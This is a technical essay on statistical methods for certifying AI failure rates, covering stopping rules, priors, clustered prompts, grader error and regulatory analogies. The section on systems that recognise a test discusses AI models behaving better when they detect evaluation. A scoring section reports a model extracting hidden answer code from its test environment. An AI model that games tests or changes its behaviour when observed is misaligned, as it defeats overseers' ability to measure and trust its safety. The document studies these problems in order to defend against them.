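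The usual reply is that when the null hypothesis is true, a researcher who keeps collecting data in the hope of finding evidence for the alternative will probably not find it. Wagenmakers and Gronau, writing about their paper *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle*, simulate data from a true null hypothesis and find that support for the null grows with the sample.

That reply works when the prior gives the exact hypothesis a probability of its own. Suppose the evaluator gives failure rates of 0.2% and 1% equal probability and rules out all others. The posterior odds in favour of 0.2% then equal the betting score with the 0.2% bet. A posterior of 95% requires a score of 19, and by Ville's inequality a system at the 1% limit has at most a 1 in 19 (5.3%) chance of ever reaching it. The uniform prior gives no probability to exactly 1%, so evidence never builds up in favour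 of that rate, and a system at the limit eventually passes.

### Who chooses the prior

In a safety case, the developer may want to choose the prior, and a favourable one can account for much of the final confidence. The table gives the posterior probability, under several priors, that the failure rate is below 1%. One of them is Jeffreys' prior, a standard default that puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%.

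| Prior | No failures in 299 | One failure in 473 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| Jeffreys' prior for a test of fixed size | 98.6% | 97.7% |
| Uniform, plus credit for 200 clean trials | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| Even chance of 0.2% or 1% | 91.7% | 89.9% |
| Even chance of 0.8% or 1.2% | 77% | 82% |

A developer who claims credit for 200 clean trials needs only 98 more to reach 95%. Tests of an earlier version, for example, might justify such credit, but a reviewer must be able to inspect the evidence for it.

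Bayesians can defend the prior on the grounds that it is a visible assumption. A reviewer who has the counts can replace the developer's prior and recalculate the posterior in a minute, without finding out what anyone had planned to do. This is a better defense than the one Bayesians often give, that enough data will overwhelm any reasonable prior. That isn't much help with rare failures, where a few hundred trials contain one failure or none. The last row shows that an extended record can be stronger evidence than a clean short one, even though the extension lowers the classical confidence level.

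### Default priors and optional stopping

Most Bayesian analyses use a default prior that nobody fully believes. De Heide and Grünwald argue that stopping early can be a problem with such priors. To test whether someone believes a prior, they propose a bet on the bias of a coin. The gambler wins 11 cents if the true chance of heads is within one percentage point of 0% or 100%, and pays 100 cents if it is within one point of 50%. Under Jeffreys' prior this is a good bet, because the extreme rates are about ten times as likely as the middle ones. Most of the Bayesians they asked said they wouldn't take the bet, although all were willing to use the prior in a test.

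The uniform prior is no better. Someone who held it would risk $100 to win $2 by betting, before any testing, that an AI system fails more than 1% of the time.

An average over a prior means little if nobody believes the prior. De Heide and Grünwald therefore repeated Rouder's simulation with one fixed effect instead of effects drawn from the prior. In their example, a fertiliser raises the average height of wheat from 1 metre to 1.3 metres. With a fixed sample of ten plants, the calculated odds were somewhat off but still rose as the true odds rose. When they stopped at odds of 10 to 1 or after 25 plants, the odds calculated at early stops were clearly too high on average. They conclude that optional stopping makes the result more sensitive to the choice of prior.

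Some default priors also make the result depend on the stopping rule. Jeffreys' prior is one, because its formula depends on how the experiment ends. If an evaluator fixed 473 trials in advance and saw one failure, the posterior probability that the failure rate is below 1% is 97.7%. If the evaluator had instead planned to stop at the first failure and it came on trial 473, the likelihood would be the same, but the prior would differ and the posterior probability would be 99.1%.

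De Heide and Grünwald accept that people who truly believe their priors can ignore the stopping rule. But they also quote Savage and Bruno de Finetti, founders of this school, who both warned that anyone's prior is only vaguely right. So even a committed Bayesian should want to know what happens when the prior is somewhat wrong. (They also point out that the odds keep their protection against false positives when the hypothesis under test is a single exact value, as in the even-chance prior with 0.2% and 1%.)

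### Priors for the worst case

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have developed conservative Bayesian inference, a way to use a prior without specifying all of it. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes the method. The assessor states only those beliefs that the evidence justifies, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with them. This prior usually puts all its probability on a few points and isn't meant to represent what the assessor really thinks. As the assessor specifies more, the result approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian analysis.

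Suppose an assessor will say only that there is an even chance that the failure rate is 0.1% or lower. After a run of clean trials, the worst prior that fits this statement puts half its probability on exactly 0.1% and half on exactly 1%. A clean 299-trial test then gives a posterior of 93.7%, and reaching 95% takes 326 clean trials, compared with 298 under the uniform prior. The extra trials support a much stronger claim, that at most 5% of passing systems exceed the limit if the true rates follow any distribution that fits the assessor's statement. This again holds under any stopping rule.

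After a failure, the worst-case prior puts the favourable half of its probability on a failure rate of zero. The failure has ruled that rate out, so the posterior falls to zero and no number of clean trials can raise it. The assessor can avoid this only by justifying another belief, such as a minimum failure rate. If the rate is certainly at least 0.01%, one failure in 473 trials gives a worst-case posterior of 52%, barely above the initial 50%. The 2025 paper makes the general point that whether a prior is conservative depends on the test results and on what the assessor wants to claim.

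*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the approach to tests whose results may depend on one another, as they may when AI prompts are written from one template.

### Retesting after a fix

Littlewood and Wright worked on a problem that AI developers now face too. They considered software that shuts down a nuclear reactor when conditions become dangerous. The utility wanted 99% assurance that the software would fail in fewer than one in a thousand demands to shut the reactor down. Reaching that assurance takes about 4,600 test demands without a failure. If a failure occurs, engineers have to find and fix the fault, and the regulator has to decide how long the next test should be.

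The obvious answer is to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. This seems cautious, since it gives no credit for earlier successes. Littlewood and Wright show that it can be too lenient, because it also ignores the failure. They keep updating one posterior instead, starting from a uniform prior, and give no credit for the fix because nobody knows how much it improved the software. The requirement then depends only on the number of failures so far and the total number of demands:

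| Failures so far | Total demands for 99% probability that the rate is below 0.1% | Total demands for 99% probability of no failure in the next 46 demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

Under the first requirement, software that fails on demand 1,000 needs another 5,635 failure-free demands after repair, more than in the original test. If it fails on the last demand, it needs only 2,033 more. Under the second requirement, the next test is always longer than the original, at 4,627 demands or more. Littlewood and Wright prefer the second requirement for safety-critical software, partly for this reason and partly because users care about future operation rather than a bound on a rate.

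The second requirement also gives good protection against a system with a fixed failure rate. Suppose the software fails at a rate of exactly one in a thousand demands and every fix is useless. If the original test is repeated, the probability that the software passes is 2.0% by the second attempt and eventually reaches certainty. Under the first requirement, the probability is 1.6% by the second attempt and also keeps rising. Under the second, it stays at about 1.05% however many attempts there are. Each failure adds about 4,600 demands to the required total, but software at this rate fails about once every thousand demands, so the number of demands still needed tends to grow.

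For a 1% limit and 95% probability, the first kind of requirement takes 298 trials in total with no failures, 472 with one and 627 with two. A comparable requirement of the second kind, a 95% probability that the next 15 runs are free of failures, takes 284, 577 and 870 trials respectively. Fifteen runs is very few for an AI product. After 298 trials without a failure, the probability that the next thousand runs contain no failure is only 23%.

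Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that their model assumes the failure rate never gets worse, although a bad fix could introduce a new and more serious fault. Retraining an AI model probably deserves more caution here than correcting a known fault in a shutdown system, because retraining can change behaviour unrelated to the failure.

### The optstop tool

The UK AI Security Institute's optstop applies Bayesian updating to AI benchmarks in which the model attempts each item (a question or task) several times. A main reason Pilditch gives for choosing a Bayesian design is that the stopping rule is irrelevant.

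For pass/fail scores, the software uses a hierarchical model. Each item $i$ has its own success rate $\theta_i$, and these rates vary around a mean for the whole group of items:

$$\log\frac{\theta_i}{1-\theta_i} = \mu + \sigma z_i, \qquad z_i \sim \text{Normal}(0,1), \qquad s_i \sim \text{Binomial}(n_i, \theta_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the number of successes in $n_i$ attempts. The group mean $\mu$ has a normal prior centred on a 50% success rate, and $\sigma$ measures how much the items differ. The model pulls the estimates for items with few attempts towards the group mean. To keep the computation stable, it also holds every $\theta_i$ between about 0.25% and 99.75%. The estimated failure rate therefore can't go below about 0.25%, so the tool could support a failure-rate limit of 1% but not 0.1%.

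optstop has two rules for ending a group early. The precision rule stops when the 97% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, is less than five percentage points wide. The stabilisation rule fits a line through the most recent widths and stops when it is almost flat, for noisy groups that would take too long to reach five points. The fivefold caution for success rates under 1% applies to both rules.

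Pilditch tested the savings in "shadow mode", where the software completed every planned run and recorded where it would have stopped, so that the early score could be compared with the full score on the same data. The nine settings combined three kinds of scoring with low, middling and high performance, on about 200 items with ten attempts each. Savings were 59% to 84% for pass/fail scores and 93% to 97% for continuous ones, and the lowest figure, 57%, came from a 0-to-10 rubric. No score moved by more than 2.2 percentage points. AISI's introduction to the tool, *Optimal stopping*, recommends trying it first on finished evaluations, then in shadow mode, and then letting it stop live runs.

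Fixed samples of the same sizes also stayed close to the full results, within 1.7 points for pass/fail scores. Most of the saving therefore comes from running fewer trials than planned, and optstop adds a way to find a suitable number without knowing it beforehand.

The extra caution for rare successes was never triggered in these nine settings, since the lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on synthetic data with a success rate of 0.65%. The software stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7% without the caution, but continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8% with it. However, the caution applied to any estimate below 10% in this test, while in the released version it applies only below 1%. An early estimate of 2.7% would not trigger it, so the released version might well have stopped at 120 trials too.

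The 94% intervals also fell short of their stated coverage. In simulations with a known average success rate and no early stopping, they contained that average only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to small samples and differences between items, and stresses that optstop guarantees a narrow interval, not a given rate of coverage.

A more specific explanation that fits the numbers is that the software estimates the average over the items it has tested, so its interval leaves out the uncertainty from which items were sampled. In these simulations, the choice of items accounts for half of the variance, and omitting it would by itself reduce the coverage of a 94% interval to about 82%. The interval is then roughly right for the tested items but too narrow for the wider population they are supposed to represent.

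## The case that what was sampled matters more than when testing stopped

Like the optstop interval, exact plans, betting scores and posterior probabilities can leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test items. They all assume that each trial adds new information, that the test cases resemble real use, and that the scoring is correct. When an assumption fails, the error can be many times larger than the error from an unplanned extension of testing. An evaluator might therefore do better to spend a spare week on the test cases than on the stopping rule.

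### Thirty prompts run ten times

Suppose an evaluator runs 30 prompts ten times each and sees no failures. For 300 independent trials, the 95% upper bound would be 1.0%. But answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if answers to one prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if they always agree. With $m$ runs per prompt, $n$ trials carry about as much information as

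$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 300 trials are worth about 55, and the upper bound rises to about 5.3%.

This is an approximation. The formula describes how clustering affects the variance of an average, and Kaur calls its use in a binomial calculation a heuristic. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each prompt its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. In this example, that model gives a bound of 3.4%. The bound is higher if the failures are concentrated in a few prompts, because a sample of 30 is then more likely to miss them. If about nine in ten prompts never fail and the rest fail about half the time, the bound is 5.0%, the highest possible for the same correlation.

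An evaluator who knows nothing about the correlation can count each prompt as one trial that fails if any of its runs fails. That leaves 30 independent trials.

| Treatment of 300 clean trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 300 independent trials | 1.0% |
| 30 prompts, correlation 0.5, beta-binomial model | 3.4% |
| 30 prompts, correlation 0.5, least favourable pattern | 5.0% |
| 30 prompts, correlation 0.5, effective sample size | 5.3% |
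| 30 prompts, correlation unknown | 9.5% |

Correcting for two stages raises the bound from 1.0% to 1.13%. Under the effective-sample formula, a correlation of just 0.015 would raise it by the same amount.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of tasks that need reasoning and tools, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests fact-finding across documents. The researchers mostly ran each question 64 times. These correlations are for right and wrong answers, and rare safety failures may behave differently. The closest case is probably GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA tasks, where it succeeded 6.6% of the time and the correlation was 0.30. With that correlation, the bound in the example would be about 3.6%.

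Mustahsan and colleagues nevertheless recommend a standard error for accuracy that treats all runs as independent. For 50 FRAMES questions run 64 times each, with a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same question, the 3,200 runs provide only as much information as about 98 independent runs, so their formula gives a standard error almost six times too small.

Other evaluations show how much the count can shrink:

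- *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers are worth about 407.
- *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) built its maintenance questions from a smaller set of rules, with about 45 questions per rule. Correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 left an effective sample of about 130.
- *GYROval* (2026) ran 225 short scenarios 30 times each, with the models' randomness turned down to zero. The repeats were nearly identical, so counting all 6,750 runs would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

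Using more prompts and fewer repeats fixes this. At a correlation of 0.5, the effective-sample formula gives a bound no lower than about 4.9%, however many times the same 30 prompts are repeated. Supporting a 1% limit takes 299 prompts run once each, or about 165 prompts run ten times each, which is 1,650 trials. Mustahsan and colleagues make the same point with an example of 400 runs in total, where 100 questions run four times each give a standard error 68% lower than ten questions run 40 times each.

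### How rare a harm a test suite can rule out

Even with independent prompts, the size of the test suite limits what a clean result can show. Kaur calculates how often a system would produce no harmful output, for different suite sizes and true harm rates:

| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
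| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The first two sizes are those of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and SafetyBench, the largest of eight public suites that Kaur reviews. Seven of the eight have the 299 prompts needed for a 1% limit on the harm rate, and none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. A 0.001% limit requires 299,572 prompts. The comparison makes current practice look somewhat better than it is, because SafetyBench is a multiple-choice knowledge test.

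Kaur also asks when a clean result should change anyone's mind about whether the harm rate is a given value or half that value. A clean result lowers the odds of the higher rate, and Kaur sets the modest standard that it should at least halve them. An evaluator who can run at most 100,000 prompts cannot meet this standard if the higher rate is below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. A regulator who thinks an unsafe release is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds, needs the odds to fall a hundredfold. That takes 915 prompts if the higher rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

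The table looks less discouraging for testers who search for harm. Suppose an expert's attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attack then provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from a suite with a harm rate of 0.1%. Kaur chose these percentages for illustration, and notes that a laboratory can measure the success rate against unsafe systems only by trying the attack on a system known to be unsafe. An attack that succeeds equally often against both kinds of system provides no evidence, however high its success rate.

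### Tests that differ from real use

A confidence figure covers only the kind of case that the evaluator sampled. If 5% of real use differs from anything in the test, and the system always fails in those cases, the overall failure rate could be almost 6% even if testing bounds the failure rate on the rest at 1%.

Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the test sets were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries, so the sets don't represent ordinary conversation, though their designers never intended them to. They might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

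The choice of cases can also favour the developer. deVadoss simulated 500 deployments, each with eight kinds of use with failure rates between 1% and 12%. The developer declared how common each kind was, and the auditor sampled accordingly. When developers declared honestly, 0.2% of systems with failure rates above the 5% limit passed. When developers could freely exaggerate the share of easy cases, 45.7% of those systems passed. A large enough penalty for declarations that didn't match later traffic brought the figure back to 0.2%.

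An average can also hide a high failure rate in a small group of users. In another of deVadoss's examples, the system fails 15% of the time for 1% of users and 2% of the time for everyone else. A 400-trial audit with a 5% limit passes this system 85% of the time. Passing it is correct for the overall failure rate of 2.13%, but the small group's rate is three times the limit. If the auditor samples users in proportion to their share of the population, an 80% chance of certifying an acceptable group of that size would require about 31,200 trials.

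In tests for dangerous capabilities, the result also depends on how hard the evaluator tries. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. With better supporting tools, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that such tests can show that a model has a capability but can't show that it lacks one. Correcting for when testing stopped would not have revealed that the 5% figure understated what the model could do.

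### Systems that recognise a test

An AI system might behave better when it detects that someone is testing it. deVadoss calculates the effect for a system that fails 6% of the time in real use, when the limit is 5% and the audit has 400 trials. If the system can't tell the audit from real use, the audit wrongly certifies it with probability 0.002. If it always recognises the audit and then fails 60% less often, the probability is 0.743. If it recognises only half the trials as tests, the probability is 0.087.

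The 60% is assumed, not measured on any real system. But the result follows from it, because the system's failure rate in the audit is 2.4%, well below the limit. A larger audit would make a false certification even more likely, since it would measure that 2.4% more precisely.

In the running example, a system at the 1% limit that fails 60% less often in tests than in deployment has a 30% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. For a system that behaves the same in tests and in deployment, the unplanned extension raises the chance of a false pass only from 5% to 7.6%.

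Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Evaluation Differential* that an average score can't reveal a gap between behaviour in tests and behaviour in use, however many runs go into it. Their proof uses two imaginary systems. One always shows a certain behaviour in tests and never in use, while the other shows it half the time in both. Both systems score 50% when the two settings are weighted equally, so telling them apart requires measuring each setting separately.

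There is good evidence that current models can recognise tests when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 746 transcripts to 12 models, some from tests and some from real use, and asked the models to tell them apart. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one transcript of each kind, the model would rate the one from a test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The study did not measure whether models notice tests unprompted or change their behaviour.

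Vishwarupe and colleagues review evidence on whether models recognise tests and whether recognition changes their behaviour. Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, compared with fewer than 1% of real conversations. In experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert behaviour, which suggests that recognition affects behaviour. Li and colleagues note that a model may also behave worse in a test because it believes its actions have no consequences.

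Developers and evaluators have started to allow for the possibility that models recognise when they are being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the Beam model makes such remarks at similar rates in safety tests and in real traffic, except in a test of attempts to bypass its safeguards. The report adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

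deVadoss proposes a sealed audit as a remedy. The auditor chooses at random which future interactions to examine and publishes an encrypted record of the choice, which hides the list and prevents later changes. The system then handles its normal traffic, and the auditor grades the chosen interactions afterwards. The system can't behave differently for the audit because it doesn't know which interactions count. The sample also comes from real use, which solves much of the previous problem. However, this only works once people are using the system, so it can't support a first release unless the developer begins with a limited one.

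### Deciding what counts as a failure

A system that cheats on a test forces the evaluator to decide how to score the result. METR (2026) faced this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. In some tasks, the model exploited flaws in the test environment, for example to extract hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated these attempts:

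| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest and lies far outside the lowest estimate's 95% interval. That interval is valid only if the scoring rule is right. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It based its judgment that the model was not far ahead of others partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and partly on the long-term trend.

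Scoring can also go wrong without any cheating, especially when another AI model does it. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, describe the effect with two rates. Let $t$ be the share of real failures that the grader catches and $f$ the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. If the true failure rate is $p$, the grader reports failures at a rate of

$$f + (t-f)\,p$$

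Suppose the grader never raises a false alarm but misses one failure in five. A system at the 1% limit then appears to fail 0.8% of the time, and the bound after 299 clean trials should be 1.25% instead of 1.0%. A grader that misses 12% of failures has about the same effect on the bound as the two-stage correction.

False alarms make safe systems harder to certify. If the same grader also flags 1% of acceptable answers, a perfect system appears to fail 1% of the time and a system at the limit 1.79%. By the normal approximation, the perfect system needs roughly 1,900 trials to have a 90% chance of passing, even if the evaluator knows both error rates exactly.

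The evaluator usually has to estimate the grader's error rates, and Feng and colleagues do this with a small set of human labels. They adjust the pass mark for the uncertainty in the estimates, so an unreliable grader makes the test harder to pass. One of their main illustrations uses a 25% limit and 100 human labels. At a 1% limit, 100 randomly chosen answers would contain about one failure, far too few to estimate how many the grader misses. The uncertainty about a 1% false-alarm rate would be about one percentage point, as large as the limit.

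Graders can also do much worse on unfamiliar material than in their own validation tests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that one AI grader had marked as harmful, mostly from attacks on AI models. People agreed with the grader in only 1,437 cases (22%). Four other graders did little better than chance on average. The study shows that graders can exaggerate harm, but it labelled only answers that the first grader had flagged, so it can't measure how much harm that grader missed, which could lead to a false pass.

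Asking the same grader to rate an item again helps very little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had AI graders rate each item ten times. The ratings were so correlated that ten gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

### Why the stopping rule still matters

These examples show that the other errors can be larger than the error from one extension, but not that evaluators can ignore the stopping rule. That error grows with every further attempt. A system at the limit has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten fresh tests, and with unlimited tests it is certain to pass.

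One could answer that this matters mainly for systems near the limit. A system that fails 2% of the time has only a 2.4% chance of passing at least one of ten 299-trial tests. But that assumes the other errors are absent. Suppose the system also fails 60% less often when it recognises a test:

| Behaviour of a system that fails 2% of the time in use | Passes a single test | Passes at least one of ten tests |
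|---|---|---|
| Same failure rate in tests | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| Fails 60% less often in tests | 9.1% | 61% |

Neither problem alone gives this system much chance of passing, but together they make a pass more likely than not. The same would happen if the grader missed 60% of failures. With any error that lowers the apparent failure rate, extra attempts add more to the system's chance of passing.

The stopping correction also takes only a few minutes, and the repaired two-stage plan needs at most 24 more trials than the single-stage test with one failure allowed. The other errors take more work to fix. Someone has to write hundreds of new prompts, label answers by hand, or get access to real traffic, and the size of the remaining error is often unknown. Most of an evaluator's time is therefore better spent on those errors, but that is little reason to skip the stopping correction.

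Fixing the sample doesn't remove the need for the correction either, because the extension plan's 7.6% false-pass probability already assumes independent trials.

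## Which guarantee a confidence figure should give

Even with good test cases and accurate scoring, one failure in 473 trials can yield four different confidence figures for the claim that a system fails less than 1% of the time. All four are calculated correctly, but they measure different things.

| Method | Figure for "below 1%" | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single-stage formula | 95.0% | How often does a test of exactly 473 trials, with one failure allowed, reject a system at the limit? |
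| Two planned stages | 92.4% | How often does the whole extension plan reject a system at the limit? |
| Betting score, any stopping rule | 88.8% | How often, at least, does a system at the limit never reach a score this high, however long testing continues? |
| Bayesian updating, uniform prior | 95.1% | If all failure rates from 0% to 100% were equally common, what share of the systems with this record would be below the limit? |

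The first three figures all describe repeated tests of a system at the limit. They differ only in what they assume the evaluator might have done, which is a question of fact. An evaluator who followed the extension plan can't claim 95.0% but doesn't have to accept 88.8%. The lowest figure is for tests that may end for reasons outside any plan. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a method for testing whether AI models understand price charts, notes that evaluators who pay per query often stop when the budget runs out or the provider withdraws the model, and it uses a betting score for this reason.

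To compute the Bayesian figure, we take the record as given and consider the many systems that could have produced it. The choice between this figure and the other three depends on what the reader wants the number to guarantee, not on any fact about the test.

### Passing a system when the posterior reaches 95%

In practice, the Bayesian rule is almost the same as the uncorrected extension. With a uniform prior, a system can pass one trial sooner at each stage, at 298 trials and at 472. If testing ends at 472 trials, a system exactly at the limit passes the Bayesian test with probability

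$$0.99^{298} + 298 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{297} \times 0.99^{174} = 0.0500 + 0.0262 = 0.0762$$

The extension plan's figure is 0.0756. Two evaluators could therefore run the same trials with nearly the same pass marks and report different confidence figures, 95.1% and 92.4%.

How much the 7.6% matters depends partly on how many systems close to the limit are submitted for testing. Such systems are very rare under the uniform prior, but developers who have to meet a 1% limit will probably submit many. Evidence could help settle how common they are.

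An evaluator who prefers to use the posterior but wants the classical guarantee can raise the threshold. If the evaluator checks after every trial and stops at 525, a threshold of 96.8% keeps the false-pass probability just under 5%. A system then passes after 342 trials with no failures, or after 525 with one.

### What correction costs a good system

A stricter rule also rejects more systems that deserve to pass. The table compares the extension plan with the repaired plan (368 trials, then 129 more after one failure) and with a betting score that must reach 20 within 574 trials.

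| True failure rate | Uncorrected extension | Repaired plan | Betting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92.8% | 91.6% | 89.9% |
| 0.2% | 78.2% | 75.1% | 71.1% |
| 0.5% | 36.4% | 31.1% | 26.0% |
| 1% (at the limit) | 7.6% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| 2% | 0.28% | 0.09% | 0.06% |

The repaired plan lowers a system's chance of passing by about three percentage points at a true rate of 0.2%, and by about five at 0.5%. It also requires more trials. If every stage runs to its end, a system at 0.2% needs 414 on average instead of 356. But about a third fewer systems at the limit pass.

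The evaluator can run more trials instead of rejecting more systems. A single-stage test of 628 trials with two failures allowed has a false-pass probability just under 5%, and it passes a system with a 0.2% failure rate about 87% of the time. Both figures are better than the uncorrected plan's. The uncorrected plan uses fewer trials, so the choice depends on whether that saving justifies the weaker guarantee.

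### Savings and reliability in benchmark tests

The best measurements of this trade-off for AI come from benchmark scores. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Ofir Arviv and colleagues at IBM Research replayed the results of 206 vision-language models, which take both images and text, on a benchmark of 14,400 examples. They added examples in batches of 100, checked the results after each batch, and corrected for the repeated looks with Pocock's method. The number of examples needed to score one model depended heavily on the precision wanted:

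| 95% interval around the score | Share of the benchmark needed |
|---|---|
| ±3 points | about 15% |
| ±2.5 points | 20% |
| ±2 points | about 30% |
| ±1.5 points | about 50% |

Running the whole benchmark narrowed the interval only to about ±1.35 points. The score gives each dataset equal weight, so the smallest datasets account for much of the uncertainty, and adding examples to the large ones hardly helps. (A later experiment in the same study used 50% of the examples to get within ±2 points, for which the table gives 30%. The study doesn't explain the difference.)

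The researchers also compared 1,000 pairs of models from the top 50. When two models were more than 2 points apart, early stopping usually saved at least 60% of the examples. When they were less than 1.2 points apart, the method typically used the whole benchmark without reaching a decision. Evaluators could stop sooner on these pairs if they treated models within 2 points of each other as equal. In a simulated release decision, where a new model had to beat the old one by at least 2 points, the method used 63% of the examples on average. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, also finds that close models may need almost all of the test.

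Arviv and colleagues report that their sequential method separated 76% of the pairs, while a fixed sample of 1,200 examples separated 55%. The comparison shows the danger of guessing a sample size, because an evaluator who guesses too low may never find out that the sample was too small. It doesn't show that sequential testing is more powerful, because the sequential method could continue to all 14,400 examples, and Arviv and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed-size test gives better reliability per example.

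The study measures savings but takes its error rate from Pocock's theory. It doesn't measure how often the method declares a difference between equally good models, and it doesn't correct for testing many pairs. The results also don't transfer directly to a 1% failure limit. Even the full benchmark leaves an interval wider than the limit, and the method relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when a batch of 100 contains one failure on average.

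### What drug regulators ask for

Drug regulators have faced this choice for decades, and they mostly ask for a limit on the false-pass probability of the whole procedure. In the United States, a conventional drug trial almost always has to keep the chance of a false claim of effectiveness at or below 2.5% across all its primary and secondary questions. At that standard, the clean test in the running example would need 368 trials instead of 299.

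FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is the current international text on trials whose design can change partway through. It is a draft from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for drug regulators and companies. It covers only changes that the sponsor, usually a drug company, planned before the trial. ICH asks sponsors to specify the number and timing of looks at the data, the expected rule for each decision and the method of analysis. Sponsors must then show how often a drug that doesn't work would pass under the whole design.

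ICH's first reason is that controlling false claims of effectiveness is an essential part of a regulator's decision. Its second is that when a trial can be changed partway through, ordinary formulas usually understate the chance of a false claim and give a biased estimate of the benefit. That chance can more than double if the interim result determines the final sample size, compared with an increase of about half under the extension plan.

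Some of ICH's advice applies to AI tests almost unchanged. ICH recommends that rules for abandoning an unpromising trial be "nonbinding", so that the error probability stays controlled even if the sponsor ignores them and continues. For the three-stage extension plan, this means reporting a false-pass probability of 9.3%, which allows for continuing after two early failures, rather than 8.5%. ICH also suggests that sponsors who estimate the error probability by simulation may need 100,000 or more simulated trials. With 100,000 trials, an estimate near 2.5% has a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points.

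ICH is less strict about exploratory trials, because separate trials usually confirm their findings. An AI developer who compares versions during training is in a similar position, as long as someone later tests the chosen version on fresh cases.

E20 is not yet final. *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, from the Swiss regulator Swissmedic, reports that the guideline ICH finalised in June 2026 was one on clinical practice. Until E20 is final, regional guidance remains valid, including FDA's 2019 guidance on adaptive trials. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports that companies object to part of the draft because justifying an adaptive design seems to take more work than justifying an ordinary one.

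Regulators have become more open to Bayesian methods, but under conditions that bear directly on the 95.1% figure. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft from January, describes several ways to choose the posterior probability at which a trial succeeds:

- The sponsor can set the threshold so that the classical error rate stays within its limit, as the 96.8% threshold does in the running example. FDA considers this potentially useful when the prior expresses a lack of relevant information, or when Bayesian methods serve only to run a complicated adaptive design.
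- The sponsor can take the posterior at face value if the prior accurately summarises what people knew before the trial. A posterior of 98% then means a 2% chance that the drug is ineffective, and the sponsor and FDA discuss whether that is low enough.
- The sponsor can choose the threshold that minimises expected loss, counting both the harm of approving an ineffective drug and the harm of rejecting an effective one.

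The uniform prior fits only the first of these descriptions, because it represents a lack of information rather than anyone's real belief about AI systems. By FDA's reasoning, an evaluator who uses it should probably calibrate the threshold instead of reading 95.1% as the chance that the system is below the limit.

Sponsors who interpret the posterior directly still have to show how often their conclusions would be wrong. FDA points out that the Bayesian false positive rate is the share of successful drugs that are ineffective, whereas the classical rate is the share of ineffective drugs that succeed. Sponsors calculate the Bayesian rate under several plausible assumptions about the drug, including pessimistic ones, and these assumptions can differ from the prior in the final analysis. The same check would reveal the problem with the uniform prior in the running example, because when most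 submissions are close to the limit, far more than 5% of passing systems can be above it.

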